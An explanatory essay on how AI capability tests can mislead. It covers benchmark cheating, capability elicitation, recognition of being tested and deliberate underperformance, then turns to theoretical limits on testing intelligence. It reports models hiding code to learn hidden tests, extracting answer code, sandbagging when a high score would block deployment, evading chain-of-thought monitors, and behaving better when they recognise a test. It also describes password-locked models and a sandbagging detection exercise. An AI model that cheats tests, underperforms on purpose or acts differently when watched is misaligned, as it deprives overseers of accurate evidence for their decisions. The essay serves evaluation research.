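METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, Sol concealed code in its intermediate submissions, and the code revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it tested with the same harness.

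An invented example shows why the rule matters so much. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, fails four and cheats on three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 43 per cent if the evaluator discards those runs and 60 per cent if cheating counts as success. With the slope of 0.6 used earlier for METR's curve, those rates imply horizons of about 6, 11 and 26 hours. The real estimates differ by even more, probably because METR has so few long tasks that a handful of runs can shift the curve substantially.

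None of the three rules measures exactly what a developer wants to know. If cheating counts as failure, the estimate may be too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut had not been there. If cheating counts as success, the estimate is too high for ordinary programming, because finding a shortcut is a real skill but a different one from writing the working software a customer wants. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

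The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that an agent answers by searching the web. A better detection method found 11 answers that a group of agents had reached in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the leaked material and repeated those questions, the agents still got 8 of the 11 right, and the overall score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent. Eleven web searches are weak evidence about 16-hour programming tasks, but here counting every shortcut as a failure would have understated what the agents could do.

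Rerunning tasks only helps with cheating that the evaluator notices. METR also thinks its prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator could get a different rate from the same model. It considered none of its three estimates robust, so it relied on other benchmark results supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. This was reasonable, but reasoning from a trend is least reliable when an ability has just jumped, which is when a developer most needs the test.

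### How hard the testers tried

Testers can bring out more of a model's ability with better prompts, tools, extra computation or fine-tuning. Tools, for example, let the model run a program and read the error message before trying again, and extra computation allows longer reasoning or more attempts. Fine-tuning results are harder to interpret because fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. Training on a few examples may only make the model use an ability it already has, but training on many can teach it something new.

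Testers can't easily tell how much ability they have missed, because nobody knows a model's true level. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by deliberately hiding abilities. They trained capable models to answer like much weaker ones unless the prompt contained a password. In the programming experiment, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model imitated a 1-billion-parameter model. The researchers could measure the full ability by using the password, and they then tried to recover it without the password by fine-tuning the models.

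On tasks that required long answers, such as writing code, a single correct example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this may be because a multiple-choice answer is only a letter, so each example carries less information and is easier to memorise. Examples of one recognisable kind of problem also improved performance on other kinds, and sometimes unlocked abilities hidden behind a different password.

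The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. When the examples came from a weak model, the locked model ended up better than the weak model but below its own full ability, however many examples were used. Reinforcement learning still recovered most of the hidden performance when the researchers had only poor examples but could recognise a good answer, as long as the examples weren't too poor. When the task was explaining faults in code, even good examples left the model well below its full ability, probably because it could not imitate them well.

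These results suggest that fine-tuning should be part of any serious test for a dangerous ability. They also show that it may fail when a model can do something no human expert can, because nobody can write correct examples and it may be hard even to recognise a correct answer.

Password-locked models could also help a developer estimate the detection rate that nobody could measure in the worked example on safeguards, where a test was useful only if it detected more than 80 per cent of dangerous models. She could hide a known, harmless ability in several copies of her model, mix them with unaltered copies and see how often her testers found it. The result would probably overstate the detection rate, since an ability locked on purpose may be easier to recover than one that stays hidden for other reasons. But a team that missed half of the locked abilities would have reason to doubt its other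 tests.

### Can a model recognise a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. Researchers usually measure it by showing the model a transcript of a conversation and asking whether it came from a test or from real use. They summarise the answers as an AUROC, which is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test conversation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

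In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell a test from real use, using 1,000 conversations from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of the nine leading models in Needham's study scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reports that the best model still scored below a simple human baseline.

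*EvalDetectBench* tested 12 models on 746 newer conversations. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model tested from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than that company's older ones. These scores are not directly comparable with Needham's, because both the conversations and the questions were different.

A model's measured rate of "awareness" depends partly on what researchers ask. GPT-5.4 classed at most 5 per cent of tasks from SWE-bench and GDPval as tests when asked about the motivation behind them, but over 89 per cent when asked where the same conversations had come from. Both answers make sense, since GDPval consists of realistic professional tasks that belong to a benchmark. Needham's team had chosen its questions to suit GPT-4.1, and Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that using one fixed set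 of questions for every model could understate AUROC by up to 0.08.

The results also depended on which models wrote the real conversations. All the models rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. So a model can appear better at recognising tests just because the comparison set contains more of Claude's writing.

Some apparent awareness of being tested is only familiarity with exam formats. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 open-weight models, and 24 distinguished tests from real requests better than chance. The researchers then used prompts in which some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some tests looked like casual chat. Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to chance, and the best model reached only 0.622. The tested models had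 at most 32 billion parameters, so today's leading models may rely less on format.

Even a perfect measurement of this kind would show only what a model can recognise when asked, not whether it thinks about the matter unprompted or behaves differently when it does.

### Does recognising a test change the result?

Much of the evidence on unprompted awareness comes from models' chains of thought. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied part of o3's training, before the model had any safety training. Early in this stage, o3's reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 2 per cent of samples from such tests. By the end, it did so in 20.6 per cent, although none of the training used alignment tests. They cite earlier work on o3, done with Apollo Research,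 which found that such thoughts affected how often the model misbehaved.

On capability tests, the rate stayed at zero, but the measure counted only thoughts about alignment tests, which would hardly come up during a difficult engineering task. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also tracked a broader behavior they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it, beyond what the task's scenario describes. In one test with an impossible programming task, the model reasoned about whether hidden tests would catch its workaround. Metagaming increased on both alignment and capability tests. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because metagaming also increased in a task where the length of reasoning hardly changed.

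Safety training had mixed effects. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of samples between the end of this training stage and the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the test. In the impossible programming task, metagaming barely fell, from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent.

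Recent system cards report awareness of being tested in newer models too. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models. For Mythos 5, Anthropic reported significant rates of awareness that the model did not always put into words, so counting the mentions gives only a lower bound. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses "metagaming" for any reasoning about grading or monitoring. Such reasoning makes a test result misleading only when the model acts on it in a way that undermines what the result is supposed to mean, which the card calls "oversight gaming".

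If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, an increase in recognition alone can make its conduct appear to improve. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of situations it takes for real and 2 per cent of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises a fifth of the tests, the measured rate is 8.4 per cent. If a later version recognises four-fifths, the measured rate falls by more than half, to 3.6 per cent, although the model behaves the same as before with real users. An increase of this size is realistic. *EvalDetectBench* cites figures from Claude Sonnet 4.5's system card in which the model's spoken awareness of being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training.

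Anthropic tried suppressing Claude Opus 4.6's internal signals of awareness that it was being tested. The company, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reported modest increases in some bad behaviour, mainly going along with harmful instructions and misuse, and limited effects on other tests. Anthropic suggested that the model may behave worse in real use than its tests suggest, or that checking whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises harmful requests, in which case it would also check with real users.

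Across 35 models, Nayan and colleagues found that telling a model that a grader would assess its response lowered compliance with harmful requests from 18.0 to 13.2 per cent. Telling it that the situation was real lowered compliance more, to 12.2 per cent, so good behaviour under observation doesn't fully explain the results. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one model. Such wording may change how serious a request seems as well as whether it seems like a test.

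Capability tests are less vulnerable, because a model that recognises one usually has no reason to do anything except try to succeed. There are two important exceptions. First, a model that realises it is being tested may look for the answers or the marking program, which would raise its score. The BrowseComp correction suggests that this effect can be tiny, while METR's three estimates for Sol show how much cheating can affect a result, even if awareness caused only some of the cheating. Second, a model may try to do badly if it has some reason to avoid the consequences of a high score.

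### Doing badly on purpose

Deliberate underperformance on a test is called sandbagging. In one test by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, the model learned that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above a certain level. The released version of o3 sandbagged in 10.8 per cent of samples, up from 1.7 per cent before its later training. The researchers also ran a version in which a low score would block deployment. Signs of evaluation awareness rose during the earlier training only when the model had an incentive to do badly, so the incentive seems to have prompted the model's reasoning about being evaluated.

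This shows that the behaviour can occur when the scenario states the consequences, but not how common it is in ordinary capability tests, which rarely mention them. Tests for capability thresholds do have consequences, though, and a model could have learned this from its training data even if the prompt doesn't say so.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that when testers pushed the model to evade the software that monitors its chain of thought, it could underperform without detection. It was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down anything incriminating. OpenAI stresses that testers had instructed the model to do this, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. The result therefore doesn't show that Astra is inclined to hide underperformance, but it is still a good reason not to treat a clean chain of thought as proof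 that a model tried its best.

The most informative test of detection so far is a contest at AISI between two teams, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which hid abilities unless the prompt contained a password, and three were honest. The honest models could have odd habits, such as switching languages, that looked suspicious but did not lower their scores. The other team had to find the sandbaggers, and could compare all five models with a weaker one that it knew to be honest.

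In the first phase, the detecting team spent up to 160 hours reading outputs, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbaggers and accusing all three honest models. In the second phase, the team had another 80 hours and could also train the models. It then found the sandbagger it had missed, but still got only two of the five right. Tossing a coin for each model would get two or fewer right half the time, so the exercise is too small to show that the methods are worse than guessing. But it shows that a competent team with several weeks to work could not rely on them.

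Removing the underperformance was much easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct answer from the test restored the full ability of every sandbagging model, much as Greenblatt and colleagues had found. But honest models sometimes improved too, so a gain didn't prove sandbagging. Suppose one model rises from 40 to 75 per cent after such training and another rises from 60 to 68. The second may have been hiding a little ability, or it may have learned what kind of answer the test required. The developer can use 75 and 68 as the scores when deciding on safeguards, without knowing whether either model was sandbagging. She would need to know that before trusting either to work unsupervised, because deliberate underperformance is bad conduct even when the hidden ability is harmless.

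Greenblatt and colleagues found that training a model on one kind of problem could reveal hidden ability on others. In AISI's exercise, however, training on tasks where a model was not sandbagging failed to reveal the tasks where it was. The team that prepared AISI's models was trying to defeat such methods, so it is safer to plan for that result and assume that an evaluator needs correct examples of any task where she suspects sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training for now, but warn that models sandbagging for their own aims may respond differently from models trained to do it.

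METR is somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved visibly. If OpenAI's monitoring caught the model cheating and concealing what it had done, it would probably also catch worse tendencies, such as systematically seeking power. This is only moderately reassuring, because crude cheating is easier to catch than careful concealment. METR might become more worried if later models showed far fewer such faults, since they could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that outsiders cannot tell whether such models behave better or just hide their faults better without deep access to a company's internal systems.

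### What to report with a score

Carro and colleagues recommend that evaluators record access, settings, tools and limits on the length of a test. Given the cases above, this list needs some additions.

| What to report | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| What the harness let the model remember between steps | Avoid comparing scores like Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% |
| Reasoning effort, number of attempts and cost | Judge whether a user or attacker could afford the same performance |
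| How often the model cheated, how the evaluator found out, and the score under each marking rule | See whether the conclusion depends on the rule |
| The strongest elicitation tried, including any fine-tuning, and how well the same testers recovered a known hidden ability | Judge how much a low score might be missing |
| How often the model showed signs of recognising the test, and its results with and without them | Judge whether good conduct is likely to continue in real use |
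| Who could change or block the report | Decide how much to rely on it |

Comparing runs with and without signs of awareness can be misleading because a model may recognise a test without saying so. The tests it recognises may also be less realistic, which could affect its behaviour in other ways. Evaluators can partly address these problems by making matched versions of a test that differ only in how artificial they look.

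METR's report on Sol illustrates the last row. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response to OpenAI's review, but it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

An evaluator often has to choose between testing every model under the same conditions and testing each under the conditions that bring out its best performance. If she can run both tests, she should publish both scores along with the test conditions, as ARC Prize now plans to do. If she can run only one and wants to know whether a model is dangerous, she should choose the one that brings out its best performance.

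## Could observation ever settle how intelligent a system is?

Evaluators can fix a harness that discards a model's reasoning, and they can close a loophole and rerun a task. But philosophers and computer scientists have argued since 1950 about whether even perfect tests and unlimited time would show how intelligent a system is. Part of the argument is about what "intelligent" means, and part consists of mathematical proofs about what an observer can learn.

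### Judging by conversation

The mathematician Alan Turing thought the question of whether machines can think was too vague to discuss. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he proposed replacing it with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. If judges could not reliably tell them apart, he saw no good reason to deny that the machine was thinking. He pointed out that nobody can observe another person's thoughts either, and that people normally assume others think because of how they behave.

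Turing accepted that a machine might think so differently from a person that it would lose the imitation game. He treated winning as sufficient but not necessary evidence of thinking. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, thinks machines can now pass as human in this game.

The imitation game cannot show how far a machine exceeds human ability, because the machine has to hide any ability that people lack in order to win. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the judge asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The answer comes after about 30 seconds and is wrong by 100. An instant, correct answer would have revealed that it came from a machine.

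The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that even a perfect result in a conversation test would not prove intelligence. He imagined programmers storing every sensible conversation that could take place in a test of fixed length, say an hour. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and sends the next line. It would do as well as a person, but only by looking up its replies. Block concluded that intelligence depends both on a system's answers and on how it produces them.

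The usual reply is that no such table could exist. Suppose the judge has only ten sensible choices for each word and types 100 words. The table would need entries for 10¹⁰⁰ possible sets of messages, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber made a reply of this kind in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007).

The same arithmetic applies to a real model. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. If each stored answer took 100 bits, it could hold about 160 billion answers, too few to cover everything the judge might have typed by the twelfth word. A model that still answers sensibly past the twelfth word must be computing at least some of its answers from learned patterns.

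Block was objecting to a definition of intelligence, so his table only had to be logically possible. If being intelligent *meant* being able to converse sensibly, the table would be intelligent, even if nobody could build it. The objection still works against that definition, but it is a much weaker warning against treating sensible conversation as evidence of intelligence, because nobody will ever meet such a machine.

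Look-up remains a practical worry when the questions are predictable. The arithmetic applies to a judge who can type anything. If she always asks the same 500 questions, a table with 500 answers is enough. Public benchmarks are much closer to a fixed list of questions, and some models could reproduce original fixes from SWE-bench Verified. A real system can also look up some answers and work out others, so evidence that it works out some doesn't show how many it looks up. An evaluator who wants to learn about intelligence from conversation therefore needs long exchanges and questions that nobody could have prepared for.

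### Is there a perfect test for intelligence?

*Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a computer science preprint by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), gives a separate reason for doubt. It argues that people may not even know when superintelligent machines, meaning machines far more intelligent than the most gifted people, have arrived. The claim takes up only a short passage of the preprint, which is mainly about whether anyone could guarantee that such a machine would not harm people. A journal published a later version in 2021.

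They base the claim on a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers properties of what a program does, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly determine for every possible program whether it has the property. Mathematicians call this kind of property undecidable.

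For example, suppose everyone agrees that a program, G, is intelligent, and we build a new program that runs G only after finding an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted, no such number exists. If the conjecture is true, the new program will search forever without answering anything, but if it is false, the program will eventually find the number and then answer as well as G.

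A perfect detector of intelligence would have to settle the conjecture to classify this program. Someone could also replace the search with any other program and use the detector to find out whether that program ever finishes. This is the halting problem, and Turing showed that no procedure can solve it for every program, so a perfect detector cannot exist. Alfonseca and colleagues use the same construction for harm, with a program that runs another program to the end and then hurts people.

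An observer who simply waits will know that a program can answer brilliantly if it starts to do so, but however long it stays silent, she cannot conclude that it never will.

### Why the theorem proves less than it seems to

The physicist Matthew Fox disputes the argument in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024). He points out that Rice's theorem covers only traits that depend entirely on a machine's inputs and outputs, which he calls semantic. If one machine has a semantic trait, so does every other machine that gives the same answers. A syntactic trait depends at least partly on how the machine works. For example, some machines have exactly ten internal states and others don't, and anyone can check this by counting.

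The answer depends on whether two machines that always give the same answers must be equally intelligent. Fox thinks not, because speed matters. People would hardly have found ChatGPT as intelligent, he argues, if it had taken a year to reply to every query. Adding pointless loops to any program can make it arbitrarily slow without changing its answers. If intelligence requires answering within some time limit, a machine can therefore lose it while still giving the same answers. Intelligence would then be a syntactic property, and Rice's theorem would not apply.

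Fox presents the time limit as a conjecture. He also proves that some syntactic traits are undecidable, such as having a given number of states and always finishing. A trait can therefore fall outside Rice's theorem and still have no perfect test. Adding a finite number of machines to a semantic trait doesn't make it decidable either. He concludes that the question remains open until someone defines intelligence more precisely.

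Undecidability returns even with a time limit under one natural definition of intelligence, which requires good answers to questions of every length. A modified version of the earlier program answers a question of *n* characters exactly as G would, unless Goldbach's conjecture fails for some even number up to *n*, in which case it answers with nonsense. The check is quick, so the program is nearly as fast as G, but it answers questions of *every* length well only if the conjecture is true. To judge this program, a perfect detector would again have to settle the conjecture, and with other programs in place of the check, it would again have to solve the halting problem.

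This example also shows that the result matters little in practice. Mathematicians have checked the conjecture for every even number up to at least 10¹⁸, so nobody will ever type a question long enough to reveal a difference between this program and G. If questions have a maximum length and answers have a time limit, an observer can in principle ask every question and reach a verdict. In practice there are too many questions to ask, which is the same difficulty Block's programmers would have had.

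Undecidability for arbitrary programs does not rule out a verdict on one particular system either, as Fox stresses. Anyone who reads a program that answers 57 to every question can see that it is not intelligent. Alfonseca and colleagues give a harder example in their preprint, the search for the "busy beaver". This is the very simple machine of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. No general method can identify these machines. In 2016, about 40 machines with five working states remained that researchers believed, but could not prove, would run for ever. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled every five-state case, although the general problem remains undecidable.

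Today's language models are also easier to test than arbitrary programs because their answers always end. Scoring the possible next tokens takes a fixed amount of computation, and developers limit the length of an answer. Anyone who wants to know how a model responds to a given question can therefore run it and see. An agent that works for weeks with its own notes and tools is closer to an arbitrary program.

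Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can prove things about restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that the restrictions would make a superintelligent machine useless for problems like epidemics or climate change. They are probably right that nobody will soon prove how such a machine behaves, but a developer deciding on safeguards needs a probability, which Rice's theorem does not prevent her from estimating. She can also refuse to release a system she cannot assess. Fox, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, observes that people choose what goes into the machines they build and need not judge them as if the machines had arrived from outer space. He worries that this advantage is shrinking, because developers understand so little of how their models work.

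### What a judge can learn from a sharper system

Rice's theorem applies even to an observer who can read the whole program. An evaluator who sees only questions and answers has less information, and she has limits of her own. In the single-author preprint *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) works out what those limits imply.

Mahran's theory starts from the axiom that an agent's response to an input depends only on how it perceives the input. If two inputs look the same to the agent, it has to respond to both in the same way. Every agent therefore divides the possible inputs into groups whose members it cannot tell apart, and he calls this division a partition. One agent is at least as sharp as another if it can tell apart every pair of inputs that the other can.

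Four worked solutions to a problem are enough to show the main results. Two end with the answer 3 and two with 8, and in each pair one solution has valid reasoning and the other has a flaw. The evaluator reads only the final answers. She sends each solution to an examinee, asks for a solution back, and accepts any reply with the same final answer as the one she sent. Mahran calls this an echo test.

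| Solution sent | What the evaluator sees | Reply from an examinee that sees everything | Reply from an examinee that ignores the reasoning and takes 8 for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, 3 | 3 | Valid, 3 | Valid, 3 |
| Flawed, 3 | 3 | Valid, 3 | Valid, 3 |
| Valid, 8 | 8 | Valid, 8 | Valid, 3 |
| Flawed, 8 | 8 | Valid, 8 | Valid, 3 |

The examinee that sees everything passes all four times. It gives the same replies as an examinee that, like the evaluator, cannot judge reasoning at all. This illustrates Mahran's theorem of "emulation from above", which states that an examinee at least as sharp as its evaluator can behave exactly like her equal, without its answers revealing that it sees more.

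The examinee that mistakes 8 for 3 cannot hide its weakness. All four solutions look the same to it, so it sends the same reply each time, and that reply cannot look right both to an evaluator expecting a 3 and to one expecting an 8. In this "detection from below", an examinee that confuses two inputs needing different replies must fail on at least one of them. The evaluator has to try both, because she would have noticed nothing if she had sent only the solutions ending in 3.

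Passing and failing support different conclusions because an agent can ignore a distinction it sees but cannot act on one it doesn't see. A pass therefore sets a lower bound on ability. The evaluator learns that the examinee can tell a 3 from an 8, but not how much more it can distinguish. A failure sets an upper bound only if she knows that the examinee was trying to pass, since a more capable one could give wrong answers on purpose. Mahran concludes that developers must assume a model is cooperating if they argue from its behaviour alone that it lacks an ability.

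Barnett and Thiergart also argued that tests set only a lower bound, but their reason was that testers may not have found the best prompt or harness. In Mahran's theory, tests still set only a lower bound after testers have tried everything, as long as the system can imitate a weaker one perfectly. A naive search for hidden ability therefore backfires. If the evaluator in the example treated every failed echo test as a sign of concealment, she would accuse the honest examinee that cannot read an 8 and clear the one that was hiding its skill.

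A better evaluator helps, up to a point. Suppose a colleague who checks only the reasoning joins the evaluator, who reads only the final answers. Together they can tell all four solutions apart, whereas a colleague who also read only the final answers would add nothing. An examinee that wants to show its full ability can now do so. One that prefers to hide it can keep sending valid solutions and fail on the two flawed ones. But an honest examinee that cannot judge reasoning fails on the same two, so the evaluators cannot tell whether an examinee that fails them is hiding its ability or lacks it.

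Asking the system about its abilities gives similarly one-sided results. A test can refute the system if it falsely claims to see a difference, but if it falsely denies seeing one, it can behave consistently with the denial forever.

### How far the theory reaches

These theorems depend on the strong assumption that the concealment is exact. To pass as a weaker system, a model must be able to work out how that system would respond to anything the evaluator might ask. Mahran proves that suitable replies exist, but not that any real model could find them. A slip can expose a difference between the model and the weaker system, although it wouldn't by itself show that the model was hiding anything. The theorems also apply only to a system that stays unchanged. In several sandbagging experiments, extra training recovered most of the hidden ability, which doesn't contradict the theorems because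 training changes the model.

The system must also have no memory, so that the same input always gets the same reply. The theory does not cover an agent that keeps notes from one question to the next. If replies are random, a weaker result still holds. A system that cannot tell 3 from 8 may guess, but its chance of passing once on each is at most 1 in 4. If the evaluator tries each solution five times, its chance of passing every time is at most 1 in 1,024.

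Detection from below is certain only if the evaluator tries every input or happens to try both members of a pair that the examinee confuses. Trying every input is easy with four solutions but impossible with all texts of 100 words. Mahran does not say how many questions would be enough in practice.

For language models, the theory's most serious limitation is that it concerns discrimination, not competence. Someone who can't read Chinese can tell two characters apart well enough to copy them accurately without knowing what either means. Similarly, a model that can repeat its prompt word for word distinguishes every prompt from every other, and passes any echo test without understanding anything. By this standard, such a model is always at least as sharp as its evaluator, and its wrong answers are failures of competence, which the theory covers little. Although discrimination is not sufficient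 for competence, it is necessary, because a system that cannot distinguish two questions with different answers must get at least one of them wrong.

Evaluators can sometimes judge work they could not do themselves. Someone who could not find the two prime factors of a 200-digit number can still check a proposed pair by multiplying them. Observation is most limited when evaluators cannot tell an excellent answer from a merely plausible one, as with a research plan whose faults would take years to appear. A system much better than people at planning might therefore be hard to distinguish from one only as good as its judges.

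### What competence reveals

When a system does try its best, its behaviour can reveal a surprising amount. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of goals, an observer can reconstruct a model of its surroundings from its choices alone. This world model is a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another.

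Suppose a robot has a button that opens a door with some fixed probability. An observer who never sees the door asks the robot to turn left or right and then press the button 100 times. If the robot turns left, it succeeds if the door opens at most *k* times; if it turns right, it succeeds if the door opens more than *k* times. A competent robot picks the direction that gives it the better chance of success, so the observer can tell from its first turn which outcome is more likely. The observer then repeats the offer with other values of *k*. If the robot turns right for every *k* up to 69 and left from 70 onwards, the door opens about 70 per cent of the time.

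By asking similar questions about every action in every situation, the observer can build up a model of the whole environment. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each estimated probability is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

*P* is the true probability, and *n* is the largest number of steps in a goal that the agent can handle. *δ* is the agent's failure rate, meaning it achieves each goal at least 1 − *δ* times as often as the best possible agent.

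If the true probability is 0.7 and goals have up to 101 steps, a perfect agent's choices give an estimate within 6.5 percentage points. For an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible one, the maximum error rises to 9.2 points. Longer goals reduce the error, and with 1,001 steps even the weaker agent's choices give an estimate within 3 points. An agent that can manage long tasks must therefore have an accurate model of its world, even if it often fails.

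The theorem guarantees much less about rare events. If something happens once in 1,000 attempts, the behavior of the perfect agent with 101-step goals could be consistent with an estimate more than five times the true rate. A system may therefore be very capable without having learned about unlikely accidents. Richens and colleagues also prove that an observer can recover nothing useful from an agent that is perfect only at goals for its next step. Such an agent may have no world model.

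The proof assumes a world with a finite number of situations and fixed probabilities, in which the agent can get from any situation to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees everything and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes these last two assumptions. For agents that act at random, the recovered model is less accurate, and the result holds only if the agent achieves goals more than half as often as the best possible agent.

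Cifuentes also shows that the agent need not be competent at so many goals. The original theorem requires competence at every goal up to a given length, including every either-or combination, and the number of these grows doubly exponentially. As a rough illustration, 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024, while 2 to the power of 1,024 has 309 digits. In his version the number grows like the smaller figure, because each goal offers at most two alternatives. (The proof by Richens and colleagues in fact uses only a small part of the goals that their theorem mentions.)

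These results do not contradict Mahran's, because they assume that the system performs competently, whereas his examinee hides its ability. A robot that deliberately turned the wrong way would lead the observer to a false model of the door. To know that the robot is competent, the observer also needs to know how well the best possible agent would do, which depends on the probabilities she is trying to find. In a laboratory, the researchers already know those probabilities. Outside the laboratory, an observer could test whether the recovered model predicts events correctly. If it did, that would be good evidence that the system had learned how its surroundings work.

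*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for many things, from video generators to learned simulators, and that even a rule for choosing actions can count as containing one implicitly. Richens and colleagues prove that the information in a world model is present in the agent's choices, but not that the agent consults an internal map or plans ahead. Their theorem holds for any design, including a robot that runs on an enormous table listing the best move for every goal and situation. Block would say that the table has no intelligence of its own, yet an observer could extract a world model from it. An observer can therefore use the theorem to infer what a system must have learned, but not whether learning it amounts to understanding.

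### Are today's systems already generally intelligent?

In February 2026 the old argument became one about existing products. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen answered yes (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" by reasonable standards. They think others resist this conclusion because of confusions about the concept, unfair comparisons and a bias towards human ways of being intelligent. They base their case on behaviour, much as Turing did.

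Critics argue that similar answers from people and language models do not show that the same thing produced them, because the two are not equally mysterious. The concept of intelligence comes from people, whose minds nobody fully understands, whereas engineers built language models and, on this view, know that they work by predicting text.

This resembles Block's argument, except that everyone knows exactly how his table works. Knowing that training rewarded a model for good predictions doesn't reveal what the model computes to make them. To predict the last line of a new proof, for instance, it may have to follow the proof. The engineers' knowledge of the training method is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks intelligence.

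The objection has more force against the use of human tests. When a person passes a hard exam, an employer can infer that she has many abilities the exam did not test, such as remembering next week what she learns today, because those abilities normally go together in people. The same inference fails for some models. GPT-5 did well on several of the abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues use to define AGI, but it could not store long-term memories. By their definition, it fell well short of AGI only months before the comment appeared.

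Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed in September that GPT-6 Astra was an AGI. Astra achieved a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with one of the harnesses, but ARC Prize did not claim that it was an AGI.

Both sides have much the same test results, so another high score is unlikely to lead them to agree. They disagree about which abilities general intelligence requires, and about whether it matters how a system produces its answers. Observation can help with the first disagreement once people name the abilities. For example, an evaluator could check whether a model can learn an unfamiliar job over several months and remember in March what it was taught in January. If it could, Hendrycks and colleagues would have to raise its score, and no philosophical question would need to be settled first. Someone who thinks that only a certain kind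 of process counts as intelligence would still need evidence about the process, which longer conversations alone could not provide.

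## What does looking inside a system add?

Researchers can look inside a system to find out how it produces its answers. A language model is unusually open to inspection because its developers can read every number it computes as it produces an answer. They can also change any of these numbers, called activations, and see what happens. Working out what the activations represent is the hard part.

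Developers have practical reasons to look inside a system. An ability may be forming before any test can show it, and a model may behave well in a test only because it detects that it is being tested.

### A measure that moves before the score

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to do addition that wraps round at 113, like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 50 is 37 (150 minus 113). They trained it on 30 per cent of the possible sums and tested it on the rest. It soon memorised the training sums but kept failing the others until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it suddenly learned to solve those too. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

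When the team took the finished model apart, they found that it adds numbers by turning them into rotations and combining the rotations. It does this at five frequencies at once, and gives each possible answer *c* a score of roughly

score(*c*) = Σ α_*k* cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers to add, *k* runs over the five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and α_*k* is the weight of each. For 100 + 50 and the correct answer, *c* = 37, *a* + *b* − *c* is 113, so every rotation is a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1. If all the weights were 1, 37 would score 5 and 38 would score about −2.

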